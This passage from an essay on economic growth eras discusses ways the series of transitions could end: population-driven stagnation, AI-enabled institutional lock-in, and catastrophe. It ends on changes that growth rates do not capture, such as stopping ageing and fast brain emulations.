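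Korotayev does not expect infinite progress either. He reads the end date as the point where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. Von Foerster's curve for world population offers a precedent, since it fitted the past well until population growth began to slow after 1968. But the curve did not predict that slowdown, so it is a poor guide to when another will happen.

None of these series is a count of transitions. Only two of Panov's 19 milestones, farming and mechanised industry, were transitions. Even if his dates were reliable, they would show how often important events happen, not how often transitions do.

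### Endings before the limits

Physical limits imply that there must be a last transition, but they do not determine which one it will be. Another transition can be possible and never happen, for example if the economy could still grow a thousand times faster but never does.

The fastest growth may already be over. Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the world economy doubled three times between 1965 and 2012, while its annual growth rate fell from about 6 percent to 3.5 percent. In earlier centuries, growth had generally sped up over three doublings. Its article sketches a model in which growth falls after 1965 in the same way as it rose before, reaching 1.8 percent in 2037 and 1 percent in 2082. The model implies about 2.5 percent for 2026, somewhat below the IMF's forecast of 3.1 percent. Center on Long-Term Risk does not consider this the most likely future, but it thinks anyone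 more than 90 percent sure that growth will speed up again is overconfident.

**Stagnation.** Charles Jones has shown how a shrinking population could end growth. If women have an average of 1.5 children, the population eventually falls by about 1 percent a year. Suppose that the number of researchers falls at that rate, and that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to their number. If knowledge grows by 1 percent this year, it will grow by 0.99 percent next year and 0.98 percent the year after, and it will never exceed about 2.7 times today's level.

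The ceiling is even lower if ideas are getting harder to find. In general, knowledge stops at

(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

times its present level, where g is its current growth rate, η is the rate at which the number of researchers falls, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With g and η both at 1 percent, and a β of 3.1, which matches the estimate by Bloom and his colleagues for the American economy, knowledge rises by less than 60 percent in total. Income per person then levels off while the population goes on shrinking.

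This outcome assumes that people still do the research. If AI systems could replace researchers, a falling birth rate would not reduce the effort going into finding new ideas. Stagnation of this kind could therefore make industry the last era only if AI failed to start another. Birth rates could also recover, though no one knows whether they will.

**Lock-in.** AI could also end the series of transitions by making institutions permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could allow an institution to keep the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. Institutions now change because leaders die, their successors interpret the rules differently, and rivals defeat them. AI officials would not have to die, and they could store exact copies of the institution's goals in many places and compare the copies regularly. If each of five copies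 had an independent 1 percent chance of damage between checks, the chance that at least three were damaged would be about one in 100,000.

The institution would also need enough power to defeat any challenger. It would end the series of transitions only if it did not want another, since one that aimed to grow would look for faster ways to do so. But rulers might well oppose another transition. Industry made Britain far more powerful than larger countries that were still agricultural, so a government that wanted to stay in charge would have good reason to ban any method that might let someone else grow 100 times as fast. Britain's ban on exporting machinery failed partly because other countries wanted the machines, but a world government would have no foreign rivals to undermine its ban.

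It is less clear that AI officials could keep the goals themselves from changing. They would have to apply old rules to inventions the rule-writers never imagined, and even a perfect copy of a rule does not determine how to interpret it in a new case.

**Catastrophe.** Karnofsky's third possible future, besides stagnation and explosive growth, is a collapse after which growth never returns to today's level. He cites *The Precipice*, in which Toby Ord considers asteroids and other natural disasters unlikely to cause such a collapse. Nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI are more serious risks but very hard to quantify.

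The chance that catastrophe comes before the next transition depends on how long the wait is. A 0.1 percent annual risk of permanent collapse would add up to about 5 percent over fifty years but more than 99.9 percent over 8,200 years. To survive, a world that stays at 2 percent growth for millennia needs a much lower annual risk than one that reaches its limits quickly. But a fast transition could raise the annual risk by bringing dangerous technologies before anyone knows how to control them.

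A collapse that left survivors might only delay the next transition. People began farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors could probably do so again. Industry would be harder to restart because people have already mined much of the coal and ore that was easy to reach, although survivors would have scrap metal and old books.

### Changes that growth rates miss

Some of the deepest changes in how people live would not count as transitions. Writing, the first states and the major religions all appeared during the farming era, and no historian can identify them in estimates of world product. If doctors learned to stop ageing, family life, careers and politics might change more than they did during the industrial era, even if the economy kept growing by 3 percent a year.

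The end of growth would be another such change. Karnofsky imagines people in a stagnant economy preoccupied with how to divide what they have, because one group could gain only if another lost. Farmers lived in something close to that world for thousands of years. Historians might reasonably call a return to it a new era, but it would not be a transition in the same sense as the shifts to farming and industry, because the growth rate would have fallen.

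A rise in the growth rate could also feel like little change to those living through it. If the population consisted mainly of brain emulations that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain, each would experience about 83 years in a calendar month. An economy that doubled every month would grow faster than any in history, but an emulation could spend a whole career in it and see it grow by less than 50%.
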